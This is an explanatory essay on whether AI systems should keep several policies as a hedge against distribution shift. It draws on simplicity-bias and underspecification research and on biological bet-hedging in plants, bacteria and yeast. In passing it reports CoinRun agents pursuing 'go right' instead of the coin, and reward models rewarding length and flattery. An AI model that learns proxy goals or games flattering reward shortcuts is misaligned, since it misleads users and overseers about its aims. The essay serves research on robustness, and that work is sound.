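# Should AI systems keep diverse internal policies as a hedge against distribution shift?

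## The question and the ideas it rests on

Machine-learning systems learn from examples and then work in conditions that the examples may not cover. A difference between training conditions and conditions of use is called a distribution shift, and an input or situation that training did not represent is called out of distribution. Standard training produces a single rule, which the system applies everywhere. An alternative is to keep several rules that did equally well in training, in the hope that at least one still works after a shift. Some organisms use a similar strategy, called bet-hedging, in which the same genes produce several kinds of offspring.

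### Two cues that always agree

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) shows that networks can ignore a useful feature when another is enough for the task. The researchers built 50,000 training images by stacking a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle. Every 0 was paired with a car and every 1 with a truck, so a network could separate the two classes perfectly by using the digit, the vehicle or both. Four standard image-recognition networks all reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then scrambled one half of the images at a time, so that it no longer carried any information about the class. The networks did no better than guessing when the digits were scrambled, but their accuracy didn't change when the vehicles were, even though a network that had only the vehicles to learn from classified them with 95.4% accuracy.

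Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the case with a simpler network and a harsher test, which swapped the zeros and ones but left the vehicles and labels unchanged. The error rate rose to nearly 100%. Those answers are errors if the classifier is meant to sort vehicles, but someone who wanted a digit reader would count them all as correct. The training images are consistent with both purposes. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many different rules fit the training data equally well. Each rule is a hypothesis, and two hypotheses that agree on the training data may differ elsewhere. If the purpose is to sort vehicles, the link between digit and class is a spurious correlation, one that holds in training but not in general.

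To describe how far such a link holds, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, define the "spurious ratio" of a dataset as the share of cases on which the spurious rule and the right rule give the same answer. It is 1 in the training images, 0.5 if digits and vehicles pair up at random, and 0 if every pairing is reversed, as in Yunis's test. The lower the ratio in the data the network is used on, the more it matters which rule the network learned.

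Systems that act face the same ambiguity. They learn a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Training had not distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". A score can easily hide this failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and better avoidance of monsters and lava could account for the difference.

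Models can also fail under shift because the training data favour the wrong rule outright, a case that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish from underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, in which case the most accurate rule on those photographs has to use it. A system that keeps only its best-fitting rules would then discard the one that works on unmarked skin. Keeping alternatives helps most directly when the right rule is among those that fit the training data equally well.

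### Why more of the same data does not settle it

Suppose two rules give the same answer on every input that the training distribution P can produce. Any sample from P then gives both rules the same score, whether it holds a thousand examples or a billion. The usual check on a trained model, a test on examples set aside beforehand, does not help either, because those examples also come from P. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, write the surviving candidates as a set:

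F^ε = { f ∈ F : L_P(f) ≤ ε }

Here F contains every rule the system could learn, L_P(f) is the average error of rule f on the training distribution, and ε is a small tolerance. More data gives a better estimate of which rules belong to the set but no reason to choose one over another. *Predicting is not Understanding* concludes that, without additional assumptions, performance on familiar data cannot identify the model that will do best on shifted data.

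The argument is certain to hold only when the cues always agree in training. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call such correlations complete in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. In an incomplete correlation, some training examples break the link, and most existing remedies give those exceptions extra weight. Simply adding more data can fail to solve the problem, even though a larger sample contains more exceptions. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a simple class of policies, training on pairs of answers with one marked as better leaves some weight on spurious features. The post that presents this work, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, adds that the result holds even with unlimited data. It also reports a neural network test with the spurious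 cues reversed, in which accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

Adding near-ties to the training data did help. These are pairs of almost equal value that differ in their spurious features, and the researchers labelled the winner at random. When ties made up a quarter of the training set, accuracy on the reversed test rose to about 70% by 32,000 examples. They found a smaller effect in a small language model that learned to recommend hotels, where accuracy with reversed cues rose from 64% to 87% without falling on familiar cases. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that in CoinRun, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

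These results set a standard for any scheme that keeps alternatives. If designers can foresee how two cues might separate, the obvious remedy is to include examples in which they do. Ties can also weaken the effect of features that nobody has named, but someone still has to judge that two answers are about equally good. The case for keeping several hypotheses is strongest for the remaining shifts, which no one thought to put into the data.

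### Why training returns one rule, usually the easiest

A training run adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its average error, and it ends with one set of weights. If many rules would do equally well, which one the network learns depends on something other than the data, and that is partly chance. D'Amour's team took production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records and trained each several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights. The models performed similarly on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour under particular changed conditions.

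Training is much more likely to produce some solutions than others, though. Benoit and colleagues say that standard training converges on the hypothesis that best matches the biases of the learning method, which for neural networks is usually the simplest one. In their artificial datasets, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces needed to draw the boundary between the classes using that feature alone. Networks trained on one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each fully predictive, used only the simple one. In another dataset, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right, but networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on new data. They scored higher on their training examples, so they had apparently memorised some of the exceptions without learning the complex features.

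Yunis's intuitive explanation is that the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is very small for examples the network already classifies well. Once the network can classify an image by its digit, it has almost no incentive to learn about the vehicle. This fits the findings of *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), where the photograph affected the output only when the digit was not enough to decide the class. In Yunis's experiments, a newer optimiser designed to give more weight to less prominent features did not get the network to learn about the vehicle either, and Yunis knows of "no generic solution".

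Several researchers credit the tendency to learn simple rules with neural networks' success on new data that resembles their training data. The tendency also appears well beyond toy images. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, pick up shortcuts such as length, agreeable tone and flattery, according to *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. This tendency is a serious obstacle to getting diversity by simply repeating the training with new seeds, which gives different rules only where the method's biases allow them. When Shah's team combined independently trained networks on their artificial datasets, the combination still relied only on the simplest feature.

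### Where diversity can live

"Diversity" in an AI system can refer to quite different arrangements:

- One network can hold several hypotheses. In a common design the network has a shared body and several output heads, each with its own rule. Lee and colleagues use the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand: one head could learn the animal and another the background. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, instead makes variants of a finished network by disturbing one layer and repairing the next, so that the variants agree on familiar data and remain free to disagree elsewhere.
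- Developers can train several models separately and use them together, by averaging, voting or selection. Such a group is an ensemble.
- A system can store a repertoire, a set of different policies for one task, and choose from it when needed. A walking robot might hold several gaits and change to another when a leg breaks.
- A single policy can choose at random at the moment of action. It assigns probabilities to the possible actions and draws one, so the same situation can lead to different behaviour on different occasions.
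- Different systems can be in use at once. If hospitals buy their diagnostic software from several developers, one flaw need not affect every patient, even though each hospital runs a single fixed model.

The arrangements can be combined freely, but they have different drawbacks. An ensemble multiplies the computation required, though it can still give the same answer every time. A randomised policy takes almost no extra storage but is harder to predict.

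### Keeping alternatives and acting on them at random

Much of the disagreement over diversity comes from treating two proposals as one. The first is to keep more than one hypothesis or policy available, and the second is to pick among them at random when the system acts. A system can keep alternatives without choosing between them randomly.

If a classifier holds both the digit rule and the vehicle rule, the two will conflict on an image of a zero stacked on a truck. The conflict marks the image as unlike anything in training. The system could refer the image to a person, or it could ask for the correct label and from then on use the rule that predicted it. In the cow and camel example, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between the heads. Daniels and colleagues name the same two uses for a set of hypotheses, selecting one with a few labels or measuring uncertainty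 with all of them, and neither requires the system to choose its actions at random.

Now suppose that no label is available and the classifier must answer. Let p be the probability that the digit rule is the intended one. A classifier that commits to the digit rule gets every conflicting image right with probability p and otherwise gets them all wrong, so its expected accuracy on those images is p. A classifier that tosses a fair coin for each image gets about half of them right whichever rule was intended. If p is 0.7, tossing a coin lowers expected accuracy by 20 percentage points but removes the 30% chance of total failure. This trade makes sense if total failure is far worse than a middling result, but makes little sense if only average accuracy matters. Using a reliable label, if one can be obtained, is better than either approach.

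### The biological idea and three questions

Seeds from one desert plant may differ in when they sprout, some after the first good rain and others only years later. Dormant seeds miss the chance to grow in a wet year, but after a drought they may be the plant's only surviving offspring. The plant gives up some average success for less variable success across environments, which is the core of bet-hedging. This works without predicting the weather because the seeds already differ before a wet year or a drought arrives. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) draws a related distinction between "instructional" learning, which follows a gradient towards a known objective, and "selectional" learning, which generates candidates before the problem arises and lets experience filter them. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution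 and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that machine learning largely overlooks robustness to a future that differs in kind from the past, and they contrast it with biological evolution.

Whether AI developers should borrow the strategy depends on three questions. Does keeping several policies, models or hypotheses improve results out of distribution? Under what conditions, given that alternatives trained on the same data by the same method may all rely on the digit? And how much less predictable, and harder for people to test and oversee, does the variety make the system?

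## How bet-hedging works

A desert plant can benefit from having its seeds sprout over several years because populations grow by multiplication. One disastrous year can undo many good ones, so a strategy with the best average year may still do badly in the long run. Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, traces the idea to a 1738 essay on risk by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who advised merchants to divide goods exposed to danger into several portions.

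### Why long-run growth follows the geometric mean

Fitness here means the number of surviving offspring an individual leaves. If a lineage starts with N₀ members, and their average fitness is f₁ in the first generation, f₂ in the second and so on, its size after n generations is

N_n = N₀ × f₁ × f₂ × … × f_n

Stearns compares two lineages. In one, fitness alternates between 2 and 3, and in the other between 1 and 4. Both average 2.5, but after six generations a single founder has 216 descendants in the steadier lineage and 64 in the other. Geometric mean fitness, the nth root of the product of n fitness values, predicts this difference. It is about 2.45 for the steadier lineage and exactly 2 for the other.

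A population's long-term growth is the product of its yearly growth factors, so a single factor of zero means extinction. Rees (1994) describes an annual plant living where reproduction fails completely in some years. If all its seeds germinate at the first opportunity, the plant has the highest average growth rate but goes extinct the first time reproduction fails. A plant whose seeds never germinate also goes extinct, because the seeds eventually die in the soil.

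Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the lineage's growth rate per generation is the average of ln f. If good and bad years arrive at random with fixed probabilities, that average will almost always be close to its expected value, E[ln f], over a long run of years. The lineage with the highest E[ln f] therefore eventually outnumbers the rest. The geometric mean is the exponential of E[ln f], so it ranks the lineages in the same order.

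The effect of variance follows from a short calculation. Write fitness in a given generation as μ(1 + x), where μ is the arithmetic mean and x is that generation's proportional deviation from it. For small deviations, ln(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2. Across generations x averages zero and x² averages σ²/μ², where σ² is the variance of fitness, so

E[ln f] ≈ ln μ − σ²/(2μ²)

Taking exponentials gives the usual approximation for the geometric mean, G:

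G ≈ μ − σ²/(2μ)

Variance always lowers G, because a bad generation takes away more than an equally large good one restores. A population that halves has to double to recover. For Stearns's two lineages the formula gives 2.45 and 2.05, so it is nearly exact when fitness varies little but less accurate as the variation grows.

A strategy with a lower arithmetic mean can therefore have a higher geometric mean if it reduces variance by enough, and biologists usually reserve the term bet-hedging for strategies that make this trade. Bernoulli's own example involves the same trade. A merchant expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles, the ship has a 5% chance of sinking, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The expected loss without insurance is 500 rubles, so buying it lowers the merchant's average wealth by 300. It still raises the geometric mean of the merchant's wealth if the merchant has less than about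 5,043 rubles besides the cargo.

### Four plants in wet and dry years

*Bet-hedging* (Starrfelt and Kokko, 2012) bases its account on an example from earlier work. Half of all years are dry and half are wet, in random order, and plants cannot tell in advance which kind is coming. Every plant gets the same weather. The population contains four genotypes that reproduce asexually, so offspring inherit their parent's strategy unchanged. Two are specialists, one is a generalist, and the fourth is a mixed type, each of whose seeds develops into the dry-year form with probability 0.44 and into the wet-year form otherwise.

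In a dry year the mixed type's average fitness is 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.6 = 0.776. In a wet year it is 0.44 × 0.58 + 0.56 × 1 = 0.815. The fitness values are relative, so a fitness of 1 might stand for 100 seeds.

| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| Wet specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
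| Mixed type | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The mixed type has the highest long-run growth of the four. The generalist comes second despite having the worst average year, and the wet specialist comes third despite having the best. Small yearly differences in growth compound. Over a century with 50 years of each kind, a mixed lineage would end up about 14 times as large as a wet-specialist lineage and almost four times as large as a generalist one, if all three started at the same size.

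The generalist uses conservative bet-hedging, in which one type does tolerably well everywhere. The mixed type uses diversified bet-hedging, which produces several specialised types. Its plants are genetically identical but differ in form or behaviour, which is called phenotypic heterogeneity.

The figure of 0.44 comes from maximising long-run growth. Let d be the share of seeds that develop into the dry-year form. Average fitness is then 0.6 + 0.4d in a dry year and 1 − 0.42d in a wet one, so

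E[ln f] = ½ ln(0.6 + 0.4d) + ½ ln(1 − 0.42d)

At the maximum, a slightly larger d gains as much in dry years as it loses in wet ones:

0.4/(0.6 + 0.4d) = 0.42/(1 − 0.42d)

This gives 0.148 = 0.336d, or d ≈ 0.44. Any share between about 13% and 75% would still beat this generalist.

### Two ways to lower a lineage's variance

The variance that slows growth is that of the genotype's average fitness from year to year. Starrfelt and Kokko split it into two factors:

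genotype variance = σ² × ρ

Here σ² is the variance in fitness that a single individual faces, and ρ is the correlation in fitness between two randomly chosen individuals of the same genotype in the same year. If all of them thrive or fail together, ρ is 1. If their fortunes are independent, ρ is close to 0 in a large population. The geometric mean becomes

G ≈ μ − ρσ²/(2μ)

Conservative hedging lowers individual variance, σ². The generalist does equally well every year, so its individual variance is zero. Diversified hedging mainly lowers the correlation between individuals, ρ. A wet specialist has an individual variance of 0.040, and because the correlation is 1, the genotype's variance is also 0.040. In the mixed type, individual variance is slightly higher, at about 0.042, because a plant with the wrong form for the year still does badly. But the correlation falls to about 0.01, which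 reduces the genotype's variance to about 0.0004.

Starrfelt and Kokko argue that the two kinds of hedging are ends of a continuum. The mixed type lowers both factors compared with the dry specialist, whose individual variance is 0.044. It also has a higher arithmetic mean than the dry specialist, so that comparison involves no trade-off and, strictly speaking, no bet-hedging. The mixed type gives up average fitness only relative to the wet specialist.

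Producing several types does not lower ρ by itself. It works in the rainfall example because the two forms have exactly opposite fortunes. Browning and Hamis (2025), in *Phenotypic heterogeneity in temporally fluctuating environments*, put a number on this with a model of cells whose growth rates vary randomly from moment to moment. Type 1 has mean growth rate μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, type 2 has μ₂ and σ₂, and r is the correlation between the two rates. If type 1 is the better of the two alone, adding some of type 2 raises long-run growth when

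μ₂ > μ₁ − σ₁² + rσ₁σ₂

In one example, type 1 grows at an average of 1 per hour, but its growth rate fluctuates so much that its long-run rate is only 0.5. Type 2 is nearly dormant and averages 0.3 with little fluctuation, and its growth rate has a correlation of −0.5 with that of type 1. A population with about 32% type 2 grows at roughly 0.56 per hour, faster than either type alone. The closer the correlation is to 1, the smaller the range of cases in which mixing helps. Correlation between errors has a similar effect when several AI models work together.

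### How much of each type to produce

The best-known answer comes from a model of seed germination in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), by the biologist Dan Cohen. In its simplest form, a year is good with probability p. A seed that germinates leaves Y seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed survives to the next year with probability s. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates each year, long-run growth is

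E[ln f] = p ln(s(1 − g) + Yg) + (1 − p) ln(s(1 − g))

Clauss and Venable (2000), in *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals*, use this model to derive predictions that they then tested in the field. The best fraction is

g* = (pY − s)/(Y − s)

Suppose that 60% of years are good, that plants yield no seeds in bad years, and that 90% of dormant seeds survive each year. If a plant yields 100 seeds in a good year, the best fraction of seeds to germinate is 59.6%, close to the chance of a good year. If it yields only 2, the best fraction falls to 27%. At a yield of 1.5 or less, no seeds should germinate, because a germinating seed would leave no more seeds on average than a dormant one. Cohen's general model also covers bad years in which plants yield some seeds. In that case, some dormancy is best only if the harmonic mean of the yields, an average that very low values pull down sharply, is below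 the survival rate of a dormant seed.

Gamblers face a similar problem. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied how fast a gambler's capital can grow when tips about the outcome arrive over an imperfect communication channel. *The Physics of Life* (2025) credits this work with the first derivation of bet-hedging from information theory. Levien, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Non-genetic variability*, explain bet-hedging with a series of two-horse races in which a winning stake doubles and a losing stake is lost. The favourite wins with probability p, and the gambler stakes a fraction q of their current capital on it in each race. Average capital is highest if the gambler stakes everything. With p = 0.6, average capital then grows sixfold in ten races, but only because of the 0.6% chance that the gambler wins all ten. In every other case, the gambler loses everything.

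The long-run growth rate is p ln(1 + q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 2p − 1. With p = 0.6, the gambler should stake 20% of their capital on each race, and the capital then grows by about 2% per race. Staking half loses money in the long run, even though every bet is favourable. Keeping 80% and staking 20% on the favourite has the same result as putting 60% on the favourite and 40% on the other horse. The best division of the money therefore matches the horses' chances of winning.

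Matching is exact when each type succeeds in only one environment. Let g_k be the share of offspring suited to environment k, d_k their fitness there, and p_k the probability of that environment. Fitness in environment k is then g_k × d_k, and its logarithm is ln g_k + ln d_k. The second term doesn't depend on the shares, so it has no effect on the best shares, which are g_k = p_k. Even if wet years are ten times as productive as dry ones, a lineage of complete specialists should divide its offspring according to how often each kind of year occurs.

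Real types usually survive in more than one environment. In the rainfall example, the dry form still leaves 58 seeds in a wet year, and the best mix is 44 to 56 even though wet and dry years are equally common. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom, 2008) shows that a matching rule still holds if it applies to reproductive effort instead of the number of offspring. It treats each real type as a blend of imaginary specialists that would each survive in only one environment.

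For the rainfall example, those imaginary plants would have a fitness of 1.55 in dry years or 1.63 in wet years, and zero otherwise. The real dry form performs exactly like a blend of 64% dry-only plants and 36% wet-only plants. The real wet form is 39% dry-only and 61% wet-only. Since half the years are dry, the lineage should put half its effort into dry years, which means

0.64d + 0.39(1 − d) = 0.5

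The solution is again d = 0.44. The same calculation shows that mixing helps only when dry years make up between 39% and 64% of the total, because no mixture of the two forms can put a smaller or larger share of its effort into dry years. Outside that range, the lineage does better with only one form. Within it, the best mix is very sensitive to how often dry years occur. If they rise from 50% to 55% of the total, the best share of the dry form rises from 44% to 63%.

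A lineage whose effort doesn't match the odds grows more slowly. If s_k is the share of effort it puts into environment k, the loss in growth rate per generation is

Σ p_k ln(p_k/s_k)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the wet specialist in the rainfall example it is 0.026, so the mixed type gains 2.6% a year on it, which compounds to a fourteenfold lead after a century. Mixing helps little when the available types are only mildly specialised, because the best single type is always close to the right division of effort.

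### Switching at random or sensing the change

Seeds germinate and horses race in separate rounds, but microbes reproduce continuously and a cell can change type at any time. The question becomes how often it should switch. Levien and colleagues review a model by Kussell and Leibler in which the environment alternates at random between states, each favouring a different type of cell. Cells switch type at a fixed rate, regardless of the environment's current state.

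Take two environments that each last an average time τ. In each, the right type grows at rate f and the wrong type at a rate lower by Δ. If cells switch at rate h, long-run growth is approximately

f − h − (1/τ) ln(Δ/2h)

The term h is the growth lost to diversity, since at any moment some cells are leaving the faster-growing type for the slower one. The last term is the growth lost to delay. After the environment changes, the population grows slowly until the few cells of the newly favoured type have multiplied, which takes longer when fewer of them are present at the start. Faster switching increases the first loss and reduces the second, and their sum is smallest at h = 1/τ, when cells switch as often as the environment changes.

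Suppose each environment lasts 100 hours on average, the right type grows at 1 per hour and the wrong type doesn't grow. At the best switching rate, 0.01 per hour, the two losses together lower the growth rate by about 0.05. Switching ten times as often lowers it by about 0.12, and switching a tenth as often lowers it by about 0.06. With more than two environments, the best rate of switching from one type to another also depends on how likely the corresponding change of environment is.

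The result depends on environments lasting long enough for the population's composition to settle. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments* (2025) finds that the best switching rates match the environment's only in the limit of fast growth, and that a generalist strategy can be best when growth is slower.

A cell could instead detect the new environment and respond to it. Kussell and Leibler assume that the machinery for this slows growth by a constant amount c, whether or not anything is changing. Sensing cells avoid the price of diversity and usually adapt faster, but they still need some time to respond. If they change type at rate H once the environment has changed, sensing is better than random switching when

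c < (1/τ) [1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/H) + I]

I measures how uncertain it is which environment comes next. It is zero when two environments alternate, and higher when many environments could come next. With the figures above and H = 1 per hour, sensing is worth up to about 4% of the growth rate, but only about 0.65% if each environment lasts 1,000 hours instead of 100. A sensor uses resources every hour but is useful only when conditions change, so random switching does best where changes are rare, and sensing does best where they are frequent or hard to predict.

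### When hedging gives no advantage

Spreading risk helps little in a large population whose members already face independent risks. Starrfelt and Kokko consider a mother that can lay two eggs in one nest or in two, where each nest has a 50% chance of flooding. Both choices leave one surviving offspring on average, but using two nests halves the variance. If nests flood independently, some mothers' losses offset others' luck within the same generation. In a population of 1,000, the smaller variance is worth about 0.0005 offspring per mother, so a second nest that lowers the average by even 0.001 offspring isn't worth building.

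Diversification is valuable against risks that hit the whole population at once, as in the rainfall example, where every patch of ground has the same weather. If half of the patches were dry every year and seeds spread over all of them, each genotype would grow at its arithmetic mean and the wet specialist would grow fastest. Starrfelt and Kokko also work out an intermediate case, in which three-quarters of the patches are dry in some years and one-quarter in others. Hedging still helps, but the best share of the dry form falls to about 30%, and the advantage over the wet specialist shrinks from 2.7% a year to 0.3%.

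**A good enough generalist can remove the benefit of mixing.** The mixed type does best in the rainfall example because the generalist's fitness is only 0.785. A generalist with a fitness of 0.796 in every year would beat it. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues call a trade-off weak when intermediate types do fairly well everywhere, and mixing then cannot improve on the best single type. Their example is tadpoles in temporary ponds. Tadpoles that develop slowly become larger and fitter frogs, but they die if the pond dries out first. A mixture of tadpoles that mature at 34 and 48 days is best when up to 38% of years are dry. Above that, a single type does better. If the ability to produce two types reduces fitness by a fixed amount, the limit can fall to 25%. When the researchers made the drying dates of individual ponds vary more within each year, mixing no longer had any advantage, because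 wet and dry years then overlapped so much that an intermediate tadpole could cope with both.

Traits that vary continuously, such as breeding date, have a similar threshold. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier theory in which diversity benefits a lineage only when the variance of the best trait value exceeds the squared width of the fitness curve. That width is the range of conditions that one type can tolerate. Below the threshold, a lineage does better by making its members more alike.

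Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist* extends the germination model to organisms that receive some information about the coming season. Even a mediocre forecast can help more than hedging. Suppose the plants in the rainfall example receive a forecast that is right 65% of the time for both kinds of year. After a dry forecast, the chance of a dry year is above 64%, the upper limit for mixing, and after a wet forecast it is below 39%, the lower limit, so the best plan is to produce only the form that suits the forecast. This raises the geometric mean from 0.795 to about 0.83, a larger gain than the mixed type makes over the wet specialist. A perfect forecast would raise it to 1.

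*The fitness value of information* shows that a cue can raise the long-run growth rate by at most the mutual information between the cue and the environment, which measures how much the cue reduces uncertainty about the environment. Suppose there are ten equally likely environments and ten types, each of which survives in only one. If an organism assigns each offspring a type at random, a tenth of them survive. If a cue rules out half of the environments, a fifth survive, and growth doubles. Hedging remains useful for whatever uncertainty the cue leaves, provided the remaining odds are within the range where mixing types increases long-run growth.

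If conditions change many times within a lifetime, every individual meets both good and bad ones, and its total success varies little. Haaland and colleagues distinguish bet-hedging from what behavioural ecologists call insurance, which raises an individual's average success. For example, a small bird that stores extra fat before a winter night of unknown temperature is using insurance rather than bet-hedging, because its lineage gives up no average fitness.

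Continuous growth can also remove the benefit of bet-hedging. *Bet-hedging strategies in expanding populations* (Villa Martín, Muñoz and Pigolotti, 2018) models a well-mixed population that keeps fixed proportions of a safe and a risky type. Its growth rates add up over time, so its long-run rate is a weighted average of the two types' average rates, and the best choice is always all of one type. According to the paper, a mixture can be optimal in such populations if generations are separate, the rate of switching between types is limited, or the environment fluctuates independently from one instant to the next. When the population could spread into new territory, mixtures could be best if conditions changed slowly, but not if they changed very fast. Browning and Hamis studied cells that switch between growth and dormancy, and found that keeping some dormant was beneficial over a wide range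 of conditions under slow changes, but under fast changes only where stress took up most of the time.

The geometric mean also predicts only which strategy wins in the long run. Stearns notes that if disasters are rare and variance is otherwise low, a riskier strategy can outcompete a safer one for hundreds or even thousands of generations. In small populations, chance can eliminate a lineage before its better growth rate takes effect. According to *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026), some strategies make growth noticeably steadier while barely reducing its average rate, so the strategy with the fastest average growth may not be the one that evolves.

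## What experiments on organisms show

Models show when a lineage would benefit from producing several types. Showing that real organisms produce them because of that benefit is harder, since genetically identical individuals also differ because of chance, age and their response to stress.

### What would count as proof

Levy, Ziv and Siegal (2012), in *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant*, list four conditions that biologists generally agree an experiment must meet to demonstrate bet-hedging:

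- The individuals have the same genes. Otherwise the survivors of a disaster may simply be mutants.
- Lineages change from one state to another and back, whatever the current conditions are.
- The states differ in fitness from one environment to another.
- The environment changes unpredictably, and sensing each change and responding to it would plausibly cost more than it gained.

A full demonstration of bet hedging would measure how much the variety lowers fitness in ordinary conditions and how much it raises fitness over a series of changing ones. The measured loss depends on which control the experiment uses. In the rainfall example, an experiment that used the dry specialist as its control would find no loss. Biologists also haven't agreed on a definition of bet hedging. *The foundations of bet hedging* (2024) finds problems with the orthodox definition and with a more liberal one that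 Yasui proposed in 2022.

Levy and colleagues describe another dispute, over why the variety evolved. Variety among cells may save some of them in a disaster even if it arose as a by-product of something else. Levy and colleagues would reserve the term "adaptive bet hedging" for cases in which researchers have shown that selection favoured the variety itself. Showing this requires measuring the environment and the fitness of each type while the trait is evolving, which researchers have rarely managed.

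### Bacteria that stopped growing before the antibiotic arrived

A strong dose of antibiotic kills nearly all of a bacterial population, but a few cells, which biologists call persisters, usually survive. The populations that regrow from them are as sensitive to the drug as the original one, so persisters are not resistant mutants. For 60 years it was unclear whether they became dormant in response to the drug or were already different before it arrived.

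In *Bacterial persistence as a phenotypic switch*, Balaban, Merrin and colleagues (2004) filmed individual *Escherichia coli* cells. The bacteria grew in narrow grooves, so the descendants of each cell formed a line that the researchers could follow. They let the cells divide, added the antibiotic ampicillin for five hours, washed it out and watched for cells that started growing again. Then they traced these survivors, called persisters, back through the film. All the persisters they observed had been growing slowly, or not at all, before the drug was added.

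In one strain, most cells died off with a time constant of 25 minutes, while the persisters had a time constant of six hours. At those rates, about 43% of persisters would still be alive after five hours, compared with about six in a million normal cells. But persisters are at a disadvantage when there is food and no antibiotic. After the researchers gave them fresh food, normal cells began to grow in about 40 minutes, while persisters took about 14 hours.

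That strain was a mutant. Persisters are more than a thousand times rarer in ordinary *E. coli*, too rare to find easily under a microscope, so the team filmed two mutants that produce many of them. In one mutant, persisters formed when the bacteria ran out of food and hardly ever during growth. In the other, cells kept switching during growth, and the persisters divided about ten times more slowly than their neighbours. Ordinary *E. coli* seems to produce persisters in both ways. Switching triggered by starvation does not fully meet the requirement that cells change state whatever the conditions, although only some of the starved cells become persisters.

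The drug itself can also produce persisters. Relias Media's *Persisters*, a commentary for doctors, discusses the filming experiment alongside another from the same year, in which ampicillin triggered the SOS response, an emergency reaction that bacteria normally use when their DNA is damaged. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-to-Cell and Patient-to-Patient Variability in Antimicrobial Resistance*, report that many kinds of stress induce persistence, and that some of the variation between cells is tightly controlled. In mycobacteria, for example, a protein called LamA makes cells grow unevenly at their two ends, so their daughter cells differ in sensitivity to antibiotics. Persistence is therefore partly a hedge and partly a response to stress, and it is hard to tell how much is due to each.

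Hedging works for the bacteria. According to Huang and colleagues, persisters are the main reason tuberculosis treatment takes six months or more, and they help explain why urinary infections return within weeks even when the bacteria have no resistance genes.

### Yeast cells that grow slowly and survive heat

Levy and colleagues looked for similar variety in baker's yeast. They spread cells thinly in rich liquid food, kept the conditions constant and photographed about 100,000 tiny colonies every hour. Depending on the strain, between 1.3% and 10% of the colonies grew at less than half the median rate. Neither crowding nor the loss of working mitochondria, a common fault in yeast, explained the slow colonies. Harmful mutations are far too rare to account for so many.

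Slow-growing colonies contained more Tsl1, a protein that helps cells make trehalose. This sugar appears to protect other proteins under stress. When the researchers heated the colonies enough to kill most cells, the slow-growing colonies and those with more Tsl1 were more likely to contain a survivor. The yeast's chance of survival rose gradually with the amount of Tsl1, whereas the bacteria fell into two classes.

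To test whether Tsl1 protects cells or only marks hardy ones, the team compared yeast with and without the gene for it. Fewer cells without the gene survived a two-minute shock at 60°C, too short a time for cells to start a defence in response to the heat. The slow-growing state was also reversible. Populations founded by cells with unusually high Tsl1 at first contained more slow-growing colonies than usual, but after about 42 generations their growth rates were indistinguishable from those of ordinary yeast.

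These results meet most of the agreed conditions. They do not include a series of unpredictable heat shocks, so they don't show whether the better survival during shocks makes up for the growth lost between them. The variety also does not fit well with a simple account of random switching, because cells with a lot of Tsl1 tended to be old, as shown by the greater number of scars left by budding. Ageing cells might need more protective proteins to deal with accumulated damage, in which case their resistance to heat could be a side effect. Levy and colleagues reply that age could still serve as a hedging mechanism, since a growing population always contains cells of different ages, whatever the conditions.

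Deleting the gene *HTZ1* or *BEM1* made slow-growing colonies more than four times as common, while deleting *SWA2* or *NOT5* made them less than half as common. These changes in the spread of growth rates did not simply follow the changes in average growth. In principle, selection could therefore act on the amount of variety, although these experiments do not show that it has.

### Choosing the switching rate, and letting it evolve

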